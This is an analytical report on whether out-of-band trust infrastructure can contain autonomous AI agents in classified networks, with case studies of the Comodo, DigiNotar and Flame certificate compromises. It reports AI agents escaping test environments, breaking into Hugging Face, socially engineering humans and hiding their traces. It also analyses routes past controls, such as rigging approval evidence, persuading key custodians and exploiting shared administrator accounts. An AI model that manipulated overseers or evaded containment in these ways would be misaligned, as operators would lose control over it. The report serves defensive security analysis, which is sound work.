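# Whether out-of-band trust infrastructure constrains autonomous AI agents in high-security networks

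## What out-of-band trust infrastructure is, and what acting alone means

Out-of-band trust infrastructure is the set of keys, devices, procedures and officials that determine, through channels separate from a computer network, which code, people and data the network accepts. For example, a technician signs a key in a guarded room, a courier carries a disk between two buildings that aren't connected by cable, or an official reads a risk assessment and decides whether to authorise a system to run. Military and intelligence networks depend on this kind of infrastructure.

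The designers of these controls had in mind human adversaries or programs written by humans. An AI agent, meaning an AI model that plans and carries out a series of actions through software tools, is a different sort of adversary and, increasingly, a different sort of user. How far these controls stop an agent that acts alone is an open question. There appears to be no published trial of an AI agent against the strictest of them, so any answer has to be inferred from how each control works, how it has failed against people, and what agents have done elsewhere.

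### In-band and out-of-band

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary applies the term *out of band* to information sent "through a separate communications channel". NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) describes in-band channels as those that carry routine operational traffic. An out-of-band channel may be direct access to a machine without going through the network, a network path physically separate from the ordinary one, or a non-electronic channel such as the post. A second cable can therefore count as out-of-band just as the post can. Organisations use these channels to deliver passwords, cryptographic keys, backups and security updates.

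NIST reasons that a compromise of the in-band channel will not affect the out-of-band one. That follows if the two are separate, but their separation depends on the particular installation and cannot be determined from a catalogue. A safer definition is that a second channel is out-of-band when someone who controls the protected channel does not thereby control the second.

Payment fraud shows how easily the condition fails. In business email compromise, a criminal poses by email as a supplier or an executive and asks for money to be sent to a new bank account. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), in *Business Email Compromise*, counted 305,033 incidents between October 2013 and December 2023 and put the sums exposed at about $55.5 billion. IC3 lists a further $3 billion in losses for 2025. The standard remedy is to confirm the request by telephone, and as early as 2015 IC3 advised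 using a number already on file, never the one in the email. The number in the email came over the suspect channel, so a call to it would reach the fraudster.

A second channel is not enough if the attacker supplies it too. In *Protecting Against Business Email Compromise and Payment Fraud* (2025), Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes a German manufacturer whose finance executive wired €40 million in 2016 after spoofed emails and phone calls, supposedly from the chief executive and a lawyer. The NCSC also warns staff that a familiar voice does not prove a call is genuine. Calling a number already on file protects staff because someone recorded it before the fraud began. Out-of-band trust generally relies on something settled earlier, at a time or place the attacker could not reach.

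On a secure network, the equivalent is a cryptographic key carried by hand. The US Department of Defense's *Defense Courier Operations (DCO)* (2011) lists keying material marked "CRYPTO" among the items that should go by defense courier. Only people with the right clearance may handle the package, the courier service must account for it continuously, and any storage on the way must be in an accredited facility. NIST gives the example of a recipient who must show government photo identification before a courier hands over a credential. After delivery, STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), a copy of a defense security checklist, requires encryption equipment with a key loaded to be kept in a safe, vault or secure room. Otherwise, staff must remove the key and store it apart from the equipment whenever no cleared person is watching. Because the key never crosses the network, an intruder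 who recorded every message there would not find it.

Such a channel can be used for delivery or for checking. CSF Tools' *SC-37*, a web copy of the NIST control, gives an example of delivery in which the key to an encrypted file goes by a different route from the file, so a thief needs both. The phone call to the supplier is an example of checking. MITRE's *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2019), part of a knowledge base on attacks against industrial control systems, also recommends using a second channel to validate data from the first, in case someone intercepts and alters it.

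### Key pairs and digital signatures

Nobody can send a courier with every message or software update. Digital signatures solve this problem by letting a small amount of out-of-band trust cover a large amount of in-band traffic.

NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes the method. The signer holds two mathematically related keys, a private key that must stay secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message, the signer's software usually first reduces it with a hash function to a digest, a short string of fixed length. It then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature:

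signature = Sign(private key, message)

Anyone with the public key can run the matching check:

Verify(public key, message, signature) = true or false

Verification returns true if the signature was made with the right private key on the same message. Changing even one character of the message changes the digest, so verification returns false. The scheme's designers also intend that nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that verifies on a new message. This protection depends on certain calculations being too hard to carry out, and NIST does not expect the algorithms in this standard to withstand a large quantum computer.

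When the result is true, the verifier has good evidence that someone or something with use of the matching private key signed exactly this message, and that nobody has changed it since. The result does not establish who signed, because anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and, in NIST's example, claim that the signatory was the President of the United States. It also does not establish that the key's owner agreed, since a thief with the private key can produce equally valid signatures. And it does not show that the message is true or, if the message is a program, that the program is safe to run.

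For this reason NIST distinguishes verification, which is the arithmetic, from validation, which also requires assurances about whose key it is and whether that party holds the matching private key. Those assurances have to come from outside the calculation. The public key doesn't need to be secret, but it must be protected from substitution, because an attacker who can swap the key that a machine checks against can make any signature pass. So the first key has to arrive by a route the machine's owner already trusts. This key is called a trust anchor, and NIST describes trust in it as "assumed and not derived". Certificates, which are signed statements binding a public key to a name, extend that trust from the anchor to other keys in a chain.

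The Verify function has three inputs, and none of them measures how clever, persistent or persuasive the sender is. An AI agent without the private key therefore finds it as hard to forge a signature as anyone else would, but an agent that can use the key gets the same result as its owner.

### What a high-security network looks like

Governments classify secrets by how much harm their disclosure would do. Under the US executive order *Classified National Security Information* (2009), information is Confidential if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave".

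Separate classification levels generally have separate networks, with their own machines and cabling or with strong encryption between sites. The people who use them hold clearances, but a clearance alone is not enough. The U.S. Army's *Classified Transmission/Transportation* tells a sender to confirm that the recipient has the right clearance and needs to know the particular information. The networks run software the organisation has approved, which now includes some AI products. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes one for disabling or removing USB ports and disc drives, and rates physical removal as stronger than disabling them in software.

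Four controls do most of the work of deciding what gets into such a network and what gets out.

- **Signing and certification.** Machines accept code, devices and users only on a signature that verifies against a key they already trust, and the most valuable private keys sit in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key without releasing it.
- **The air gap.** The network has no connection at all to less trusted systems, which is a stronger condition than logical separation, where software enforces isolation between machines that remain physically connected.
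- **The cross-domain guard.** Where data must pass between networks of different classification, a guard inspects it and blocks what policy forbids, and a data diode may go further by letting data flow in one direction only.
- **Accreditation.** A named official formally decides that a system may operate at a stated level of risk, a decision known in the US as an authorization to operate.

All four can include human checkpoints, steps that cannot proceed until a person approves, carries or verifies something.

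### Where the agent stands, and who helps it

Whether these controls stop an agent depends first on where it starts. An outside agent has no legitimate access and is trying to get in. A deployed agent already works inside the network, with permission to do things such as read documents or manage servers. A confined agent is also inside, but it is trying to escape an enclosure, such as a test environment, that its operators never intend it to leave.

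The same device can matter a great deal to one of these agents and hardly at all to another. A data diode that lets data into a network but not out does little to stop an outside agent from sending something in, but it prevents a confined agent from sending itself out over that link. It is irrelevant to a deployed agent whose work stays inside the network. Accreditation also has uneven effects. It affects a deployed agent mainly before the agent starts work, when an official decides whether to admit it and with what permissions. After that, the agent is an authorised user, and whatever it does within its permissions does not look like an intrusion.

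An agent may have no human help, help from people it has deceived, or help from people who are willing or paid. "Acting alone", or "unaided", means having no human help at all.

This definition is stricter than everyday usage. The NCSC reports that an Irish local authority paid over €500,000 on a fake invoice in 2023 without a second check. If an AI agent had sent that invoice, the employee who made the payment would count as a deceived helper, even though many people would say the agent stole the money by itself. A person who unknowingly carries an agent's files across an air gap is also a deceived helper.

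Some cases are borderline. A badly configured machine is a weak control, and an agent that exploits it is still acting alone because nobody helped it. An official who authorises a deployed agent in good faith has not helped it past a control either, because the authorisation is itself the control and is working as intended. Other AI agents do not count as people, so a thousand copies of one model dividing up a task are still acting alone.

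The distinction matters to anyone running a network because a control may work well against agents acting alone and still fail often in practice. An agent that can write a convincing email could soon persuade someone to help it.

### What "constrain" can mean

A control can constrain an agent by preventing an action, delaying it, limiting the damage it does, or exposing the agent so that defenders can respond. These four effects loosely follow NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (December 2021), which lists five broad effects on an adversary: redirect, preclude, impede, limit and expose. Redirection is mostly done with decoys and matters less here.

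Appendix tables in the guide match defences to attackers' techniques and give the potential effect of each pairing. The ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and the same defence can be rated differently against different techniques. Code signing is rated "detect" against masquerading, where an attacker passes off a malicious file as a legitimate one, but "preempt" against tampering with a device's system image, the software it starts up from. Ratings also vary for network segmentation, which divides a network into parts with controlled crossings between them. NIST lists "negate" among its effects on one technique involving software containers and "contain" among its effects on another.

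A control can also do well in one sense and badly in another. A signature check keeps out nearly all code that nobody with the key has signed. But if harmful code reaches the signer first and goes out with a genuine signature, the check doesn't stop it, and may make exposure less likely because a valid signature gives defenders a reason to look elsewhere. An air gap stops an agent from arriving over a network and keeps damage from spreading outward. But it also keeps out remote monitoring services and delays security updates, which somebody has to carry in, so an agent already inside could be harder to see and could face older software.

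Delay is the hardest of the four to value. In announcing the guide, NIST recommends impeding an intruder's movement from machine to machine to limit damage, and its control catalogue refers to raising an adversary's work factor, the effort that an attack takes. Effort is a good deterrent when it means months of a skilled person's time, but probably a weaker one against software that can run in many copies at once and does not get bored. Extra copies of an agent do not shorten the delay imposed by a locked room or a courier's timetable. Even then, the delay helps only if defenders use it, and they may do nothing if nobody is looking for the agent.

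Whether the courier's key constrains an agent depends on the agent's access. An outside agent with no helpers has almost no way to obtain a key that has never touched a network. An agent deployed on the network that the key protects does not need to steal it, because the encryption equipment already applies the key to the agent's traffic, as it does to everyone else's.

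## The argument that an agent cannot get through alone

The courier's key illustrates a more general argument that high-security networks can contain an AI agent, no matter how capable it is. The argument has four premises.

1. To gain access to such a network, or to widen the access it has, an agent needs at some point a decision that someone makes where the agent cannot reach.
2. The agent cannot make, steal or forge that decision.
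3. No person will make the decision on the agent's behalf.
4. The decision stays out of reach as organisations put agents to work inside the network.

Therefore an agent acting alone can do only what people have granted it the access to do.

If all four premises hold, the conclusion follows, but it is limited because an agent can do a lot of harm with the access people have already granted it if they have granted it a lot. The premise about people is true by definition if "alone" is taken strictly. It is still included because network operators want to know whether a real agent will stay contained, and a real agent may be able to talk to someone.

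The closest thing to a published defence is probably *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They say that people who fear superintelligence doubt anyone can stop a very capable system from acquiring power, and so rely on alignment, which means getting the system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising, but they think people can keep capability from turning into power. They propose doing this with auditing, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the old security rule of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task needs.

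Signature checks fit this view well because they do not depend on how intelligent the agent is. But the essay explicitly excludes military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs deeper analysis, so applying the argument to classified military networks is an extrapolation.

### Does access always need a decision?

The obvious objection is that the software enforcing a network's rules contains mistakes. An agent that finds one can gain access that nobody authorised, without a helper or a forged signature. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises organisations that train or test highly capable agents to expect this. It recommends designing controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

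The best reply is that some boundaries do not depend on software being right. A bug will not create a missing cable between two networks or reveal a key that has never been on the network. The premise is much more plausible for physical boundaries, where somebody has to carry or connect something, than for every login and file permission.

Under that reading, an agent might still get into everything connected to its starting point and stop only at the physical edge, which on a large classified network could be very far away. The reading also gives no assurance about logical separation, where the boundary is software.

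### Can the agent take or fake the decision?

Forgery is the easiest part to rule out because of how signatures work. Theft is harder, but tamper-resistant hardware helps, and an organisation can divide control of a key so that no single holder can use it.

A better objection is that an agent may be able to tamper with the evidence for a decision without interfering with the decision itself. An official approving a software release typically looks at test results, a summary of changes and perhaps a reviewer's comments. Most of this evidence arrives over the network, so it is in-band even though the decision is out-of-band. An agent that can alter the evidence may obtain a genuine signed approval for something the official never meant to approve.

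Such an official would be a deceived helper. But many organisations automate approvals. If the approver is a program that signs whatever passes its tests, an agent that can rig the tests can get approval without human help.

Defenders can reply that the approver can get evidence out-ofband too. The approver could obtain the source code by another route, build the program on a separate machine and compare the results. But the evidence used in each check must itself be verified, until the approver reaches something settled before the agent arrived, like the supplier's phone number on file. Tracing evidence back that far is feasible for a key that changes every few years, but much harder for software that changes every week.

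### Will a person help?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They are unimpressed by existing tests of AI persuasion, including one set in which some participants had nothing to lose by being persuaded and others stood to lose at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity. Their criticism seems fair, because a person's willingness to give £20 to charity is weak evidence that they would hand over a key.

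However, the premise could be false even if their prediction is right. Trained humans already persuade people to do disastrous things, as the FBI's figures on email fraud show, so an agent that only matched them would be dangerous enough. The victims also don't usually think they are acting against their interests, since a clerk who pays a fake invoice thinks she is doing her job.

Writers on loss of control, where AI systems act outside human direction and people struggle to stop them, expect agents to exploit this. *All Governances Papers*, a page from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, advises deployers to allow for future systems that manipulate "insufficiently informed human users" into giving them more tools and connections. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) treat this as already happening. Their post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, marking a year since the first two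 authors' book of that name, describes a July 2026 incident in which agents were "socially engineering humans". In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, also counts deception and manipulation among the behaviours in that year's incidents. It places the incidents at Level 2 on a loss-of-control scale from 0 to 4.

Those agents had internet access and could write to many strangers. A key custodian in a guarded room is harder to reach. More importantly, a good procedure does not depend on the custodian's judgement of who is honest. If the rules require a call to a number on file and a second person's consent, a custodian who believes an agent's message must still withhold the key until both steps are done. This is the best defence of the premise, but it works only if people follow the procedure.

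The argument is also weaker for a deployed agent than for an outside one, because a deployed agent has human colleagues. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, lists cleared personnel among the resources that AI models in government can now reach, alongside classified data and networks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves doubt that having a person approve every action would work. They expect the approver in most settings to become a "rubber stamp", or the arrangement to lose out to a faster and less safe alternative.

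### Will the decision stay out of reach?

The last premise is a forecast about organisations, and it may be the weakest of the four. Organisations deploy agents largely to avoid waiting for people. Each wait they remove can move a decision from a person to software, perhaps software the agent can influence, without anyone breaking in.

The US military is adopting AI quickly. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues report that AI models are on its classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, and that its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. Staff have used the platform to build agents, which are authorised to work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. This shows pressure to give AI more access, though it does not mean that an AI model controls a trust anchor.

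In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected organisations to hold back, because a system would have to perform reliably in less critical work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, and because poorly controlled AI would be too error-prone to make business sense. Then, in the summer of 2026, agents under test at OpenAI reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, maintain that known control methods would have prevented this. But they admit they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions", and they say that controlling agents as capabilities advance is not a solved problem. They still expect extra money to do more good if spent on control than on alignment.

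This admission weakens the forecast about organisations more than it weakens the rest of the argument. If a control exists but nobody has switched it on, the agent can still make the decision. A defence ministry may do better than an AI company because it has more rules and officials whose job is to say no, though the essay was not written to show that.

The premise has some support, because an organisation chooses what it grants an agent. In *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026) call an AI system's tools and permissions "promising and timely safety levers". A ministry could keep a short list of decisions that it never delegates, such as issuing keys or changing an agent's own permissions. The premise would then be true for as long as the ministry stuck to its list.

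If the list fails, the agent becomes something like an employee who may not deserve the trust placed in them. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, make this comparison from a personnel security perspective, noting that AI systems, like people, vary in trustworthiness and that outsiders can subvert them. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind.

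That claim is too strong. One of their human examples is Harold Martin, a contractor with access to highly classified information, and the acts they list include keeping such material at home and in a vehicle, neither of which an agent has. Terry Childs, a network engineer who denied San Francisco administrative control over parts of its own network, is a much better match, because he needed only the access that came with his job. They are still right that most insider-threat policies define an insider as a person, so an AI model may fall outside them. They recommend adversarial testing, continuous monitoring and controls that would prevent harm even if an agent attempted it.

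Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from the Security Level 5 Task Force, which is working out how AI companies could withstand the most capable state attackers. They class misaligned models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems as "a distinct form of insider threat". They say that defences against states overlap heavily with defences against such models, and that this first version contains no defences specific to the models.

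The Task Force does not appear to regard containment as a permanent answer. The Foresight Institute's profile *Lisa Thiergart* says one of the Task Force's aims is to contain loss-of-control risks to "buy time" for alignment research. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's description of the project, says a safe future "routes through strong security and containment". Some security practitioners are less worried about the technical side. A commentary from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, finds every move in one of the 2026 attacks familiar and recommends the usual defences, including dividing up networks and restricting outbound connections. It considers the need to treat one's own AI systems as capable insiders to be new.

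### Barriers in series

Security engineers rarely claim that any one barrier is perfect. They put several in a row and expect, sometimes correctly, that the combination will be much stronger than any single barrier.

Suppose an agent must pass three barriers and has a 10% chance of passing each. If the barriers are independent, so that passing one makes the next no easier, its chance of passing all three is

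0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

The general rule is

P(all three) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two).

Now suppose that one administrator's account opens all three barriers, and the agent has a 10% chance of taking over that account. Once it has the account, it is certain to pass the other two barriers, so its chance of getting through all three is back to 10%, even though a diagram of the network would still show three barriers.

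Most networks probably fall somewhere in between. Let *c* be the chance of a shared failure that opens everything, and let *p* be the chance of passing each of *n* barriers when no shared failure occurs. Then

P(all) = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ.

With *c* at 1%, *p* at 10% and three barriers, the result is about 1.1%, eleven times the figure for fully independent barriers. A fourth barrier lowers it only to 1.01%, and adding more can never bring it below 1%. Keeping three barriers and halving the chance of the shared failure lowers it to 0.6%. If only one improvement to this network is possible, looking for the shared account is therefore a better choice than adding a barrier.

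The SL5 draft reflects this concern in places. Thiergart and colleagues want two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites, so that a flaw in one supplier's device doesn't compromise both. They also want two people to authorise critical operations. In its text on that control, NIST warns about collusion and suggests rotating the duty, since two approvers who have agreed in advance provide no more protection than one. Giving both approvals to copies of the same AI model may create a similar weakness without any collusion, because an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the other.

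### Repeated attempts

A 0.1% chance sounds safe until the agent can try again. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

This assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. The 0.1% might instead represent uncertainty about whether the network has any hole at all. If it has none, a thousand attempts will do no better than one. An agent that learns from its failures, however, could do better than 63%.

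The agent's chances also depend on whether it can keep its progress between attempts. If it must pass all three barriers in a single attempt, it needs 1,000 attempts on average. If it can pass one, stay there and work on the next, it needs about ten tries at each, or 30 in all. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend discarding computing infrastructure after one use where possible, and limiting communication between agents. Both measures should make it harder for an agent to save its progress or pass it on.

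The 63% also assumes that nobody notices the 999 or so failures. Suppose instead that defenders notice each failed attempt with probability *d*, and shut the agent out for good when they do. If *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, every attempt ends in success, in detection or in another try. The agent's chance of ever succeeding, with no limit on attempts, is

s ÷ (s + d × (1 − s)).

| Independent barriers | Failed attempts noticed | Number of attempts | Chance of success |
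|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 1,000 | 63% |
| 4 | None | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | No limit | 9.1% |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | No limit | 1.0% |

Detecting one failed attempt in a hundred helps defenders slightly more here than adding another barrier, and the benefit lasts as attempts increase. Thousands of copies of an agent could overwhelm the fourth barrier by trying more often, but each attempt also gives defenders another chance to notice. Thiergart and colleagues justify layers of physical security partly on the grounds that layers raise the probability of detecting an intruder before the intruder reaches the protected area.

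Researchers disagree about how often defenders would notice an AI agent. Kapoor and Narayanan are reassured that the rogue agents of 2026 were discovered while they were "incompetent at hiding their traces". They say the AI safety community expects agents to learn to reason covertly, which would make failures harder to see. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that detection has already fallen behind capabilities.

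Organisations that run agents have started to treat failures as warnings. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "near-miss" as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one, and they recommend ways to stop an agent rapidly when one occurs. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that the institute added real-time monitoring after agents in one of its tests acted against real people. But the same failure can disable both a monitor and the barriers it watches. If the administrator's account can open all three barriers and switch off the alarm, an agent that takes over the account can do both.

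## Certificate authorities and how they have been compromised

Certificate authorities (CAs) are the organisations that issue certificates. A CA's private key should be one of the hardest things for an agent acting alone to reach, since it usually sits in tamper-resistant hardware in a locked room. But in 2010 and 2011 attackers obtained or forged working certificates from Comodo, DigiNotar and Microsoft, and there is no sign that they stole a private key from any of them.

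### How a CA issues a certificate and how a computer checks it

Issuing a certificate normally takes five steps.

1. The applicant's software generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. It sends the CA a request containing the public key and the name the applicant wants. It signs the request with the private key to show that it holds that key.
3. The CA checks that the applicant is entitled to the name.
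4. The CA puts the name, the public key, an expiry date and the permitted uses into a certificate, and signs it with its own private key.
5. The applicant installs the certificate on its server, card or device.

Only the check in step 3 might call for human judgement, and a CA can automate that too.

CAs generally avoid using their most valuable key, the root key, for customers. They use it to sign a certificate for an intermediate key, which then signs the customers' certificates. A browser that visits a website receives the site's certificate and the intermediate one, and works through the chain:

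Verify(root public key, intermediate certificate, signature) = true

Verify(intermediate public key, site certificate, signature) = true

The root public key is the trust anchor. Makers of browsers and operating systems ship a list of these keys with their products. The browser also checks the certificate's name, dates and permitted uses, and it makes the server prove that it holds the matching private key, because anyone can copy a certificate.

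A browser normally accepts a certificate for any domain from any CA on its trusted list. People using Google in 2011 therefore depended on the security of CAs that Google had never dealt with.

### Root keys and key ceremonies

Anyone who stole a root key could create intermediates at will, and the only fix would be to replace the trust anchor on every device that relies on it. CAs therefore keep root keys offline in hardware security modules (HSMs) and use them rarely, at a scripted event called a key ceremony.

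The best-documented ceremony is the one for the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers, and the chain of signatures begins with one root key. IANA, the body that manages the top level of the DNS, usually holds four ceremonies a year, according to its *Root KSK Ceremonies*. At a typical ceremony, participants use the root key to sign a set of working keys, which then sign the top-level records for three months.

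IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* sets the minimum attendance, which comes to 13 people if nobody fills two roles.

| Who must attend | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | Carries out the steps in the script |
| Internal witness | 1 | Checks that the administrator follows the script and records any departure from it |
| Second administrator and second witness | 2 | Keep two staff in the ceremony room while the first pair is in the safe room |
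| Crypto officers | 3 | Provide the cards that activate the HSM |
| Safe security controllers | 2 | Open the two safes, one holding the HSMs and the other the means of activating them |
| Operations security, system administrator, outside auditor, representative of the company holding the working keys | 4 | Run the event, fix faults and check compliance |

Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020), it takes seven of these people, from four roles, to reach and activate the key. The administrator and witness open the safe room, the two controllers open the safes, and three of seven appointed crypto officers unlock deposit boxes with physical keys. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the officers to come from separate organisations with no tie to the companies that run the DNS root. They must also stay for as long as the HSM is active. The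 same policy publishes the PIN for the activation cards, which is the same for every card. Reading all of IANA's files would not bring an agent closer to using the key, because these people must still unlock the room, safes and boxes in person.

IANA chose these numbers so that, if 5% of trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding a colluding group would be below one in a million. As a rough check, the chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. Each safe has two possible controllers, so the chance that both safes have at least one dishonest controller is about 0.95%. The combined chance is about 1 in 28,000. Including the administrator and witness, who would also have to be dishonest, would lower it to about 1 in 11 million if only one person could fill each role, though larger pools of staff would raise it again.

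This calculation assumes that each person's dishonesty is independent of the others', and it ignores the possibility that signers are deceived. Seven honest people shown the same wrong key would sign it. To guard against this, IANA's policy requires either proof linking the new working keys to the previous set or out-of-band confirmation from a recognised representative of the company that holds them.

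Even the DNS root key is eventually replaced. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains that staff generated the current key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. Many systems were set to adopt it automatically after seeing it signed by the old key for about a month. The new key began signing on 11 October 2026. A notice from the Japanese domain registry, JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), says that ICANN, the organisation responsible for the DNS root, reported that the change had gone to plan but that it was assessing reports of affected systems. Systems that update automatically need only the first trust anchor to arrive out-of-band. Later ones arrive in-band and are trusted because the previous key signed them, so someone who controlled the old key could choose the next one.

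### Public websites and government networks

Few certificates involve a formal ceremony. For an ordinary website, the CA's software gives the applicant's software a random value to place on the site or in the domain's DNS records, then checks for it. If the value is present, the CA takes this as evidence that the applicant controls the domain and issues the certificate. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, has issued free certificates this way since 2015, in seconds and without human involvement on either side.

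Domain validation is designed only to check that an applicant controls a domain. An AI agent acting alone can therefore get a valid certificate for a domain it controls, just as a fraudster can, but the check stops it from getting one for a domain it does not control.

Government networks generally run private CAs and require proof of identity. The US standard for federal staff cards, FIPS 201, requires applicants to present identity documents in person or at a supervised remote station. It also divides the work so no official can issue a card alone. The card generates its main authentication key and does not release it. The US military uses similar hardware tokens on its Secret-level network.

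An agent with no human help cannot present a passport in person or collect a card, so this kind of issuance may be a real barrier to an outside agent. But private CAs also issue certificates to servers and devices, often automatically. And although a card prevents its key from being copied, software on a computer may be able to misuse the key once the owner has inserted and unlocked the card.

### Comodo

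In March 2011 an intruder took over a user account at one of Comodo's registration authorities, partner firms that checked certificate applicants for Comodo. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) says the intruder used the account to order nine certificates for names belonging to Google, Yahoo, Skype and others. Comodo's own systems and the keys in its hardware security modules were intact. Comodo's systems signed the certificates because the orders came from a partner responsible for checking them.

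The failure of the identity check was enough to let the intruder obtain the certificates. Nobody at Comodo seems to have reviewed the orders before the system signed them, so the intruder needed no insider and did not have to deceive anyone when the certificates were issued.

According to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), Comodo issued the nine fraudulent certificates directly from a root. The root key was therefore in routine use, and browser makers had no intermediate to block without also blocking the root. Mozilla also reports that an internal check at Comodo caught the fraud almost immediately. Comodo revoked all nine certificates and knows of only one that the intruder received.

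Comodo concluded that a state was probably responsible, citing Iranian internet addresses, the attacker's precision, and the choice of communications sites rather than banks as targets. This evidence was circumstantial, and Comodo had some reason to prefer that explanation because it had just been breached.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, looked much better defended. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues at the security company Fox-IT describe its defences in *Black Tulip* (2012), their final report on the breach. The CA servers and their HSM were in a room behind a biometric hand reader, a PIN and interlocking doors. Two people had to approve a certificate request, and an employee had to use a smartcard and PIN to activate a signing key. The network had 24 segments, and the one containing the CA servers had no direct connection to the internet.

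An intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the CA segment through other internal machines by 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Physical security did not stop the attack because it came over the network. Firewall rules allowed many exceptions between segments, and administrators could reach every system by remote desktop. The intruder compromised all eight CA servers. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates and say their list is incomplete.

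To issue certificates, the intruder needed control of a CA server and an active signing key in the hardware security module (HSM). DigiNotar could not produce records of when staff had activated its keys. Staff had probably left some active, because some servers had been automatically signing lists of revoked certificates, which required an active key. With a key active, the CA software signed the requests that reached it. Two-person approval took place in a separate administrative program, which the intruder did not need to use. One smartcard, for certificates used in shop payments, had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout.

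Network separation failed first, then key custody. The HSM may well have prevented its keys from being extracted, but the intruder could use them without extracting them. The employees who activated the keys were presumably doing their jobs, and the Fox-IT investigation does not suggest that anyone helped the intruder. An AI agent with the same skills could have carried out the attack without an accomplice.

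Strict identity checks would not have helped either. The compromised machines included the server that issued Dutch government certificates and certificates for legally binding signatures, and an intruder who can make a CA sign certificates bypasses its checks on applicants. For private government CAs, this is probably the most important lesson of the case.

Detection worked twice, but slowly both times. On 19 July, DigiNotar staff restored a routine test that had stopped working and found certificates with no matching entry in the company's records. DigiNotar revoked those it found and believed the problem was contained, but it missed one covering every Google subdomain. From 4 August, attackers used that certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran. DigiNotar's status service, which browsers use to check whether a certificate is still valid, returned "good" 654,313 times to 298,140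 internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran. At the time, "good" was the standard response for an unrecognised serial number.

The certificate came to light on 28 August, when a Gmail user posted a warning from Google's Chrome browser on a support forum. Chrome also checked certificates for Google's own sites against information that Google had built into the browser beforehand, so it caught this one even though its signature was valid.

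The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, most browser makers that had not already done so followed, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Because the intruder had tampered with logs kept on the compromised servers, nobody could be sure which certificates were genuine. A trust anchor that many services depend on is hard to switch off, even after it is known to have failed. The government certificates remained in force until 28 September, and the tax administration accepted the remaining risk of keeping some of its certificates longer.

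### Flame

Flame, a spying program discovered in May 2012, could pass itself off as a Windows update. It carried a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft and was valid for signing software. Flame's makers forged the certificate by exploiting a mathematical weakness in MD5, the hash function used in its signature.

A signature normally covers only a message's digest. If an attacker can construct two documents with the same digest, called a collision, they can reuse a signature on one for the other. CWI (2012), the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, describes how the hash function MD5 became vulnerable to this attack. Researchers found the first collisions in 2004 and a more flexible method in 2007. In 2008, researchers used this method to create a false CA. Microsoft and several governments then barred CAs from using MD5 signatures, starting in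 January 2009.

Microsoft overlooked its own licensing service for Terminal Server, a remote-access product. The service still used MD5 in February 2010, when the attackers apparently carried out the forgery. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) says that applicants for these certificates did not need access to the company's internal certificate systems. Nobody at Microsoft seems to have had to approve the applications.

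The licensing certificates also had too many permissions. They chained to a Microsoft root and could sign software that older versions of Windows would accept, even without forgery. Microsoft invalidated the whole hierarchy of licensing CAs and replaced it with one that has a separate root, which Windows does not trust, and no longer issues certificates that can sign software.

### AI and the mathematics behind certificates

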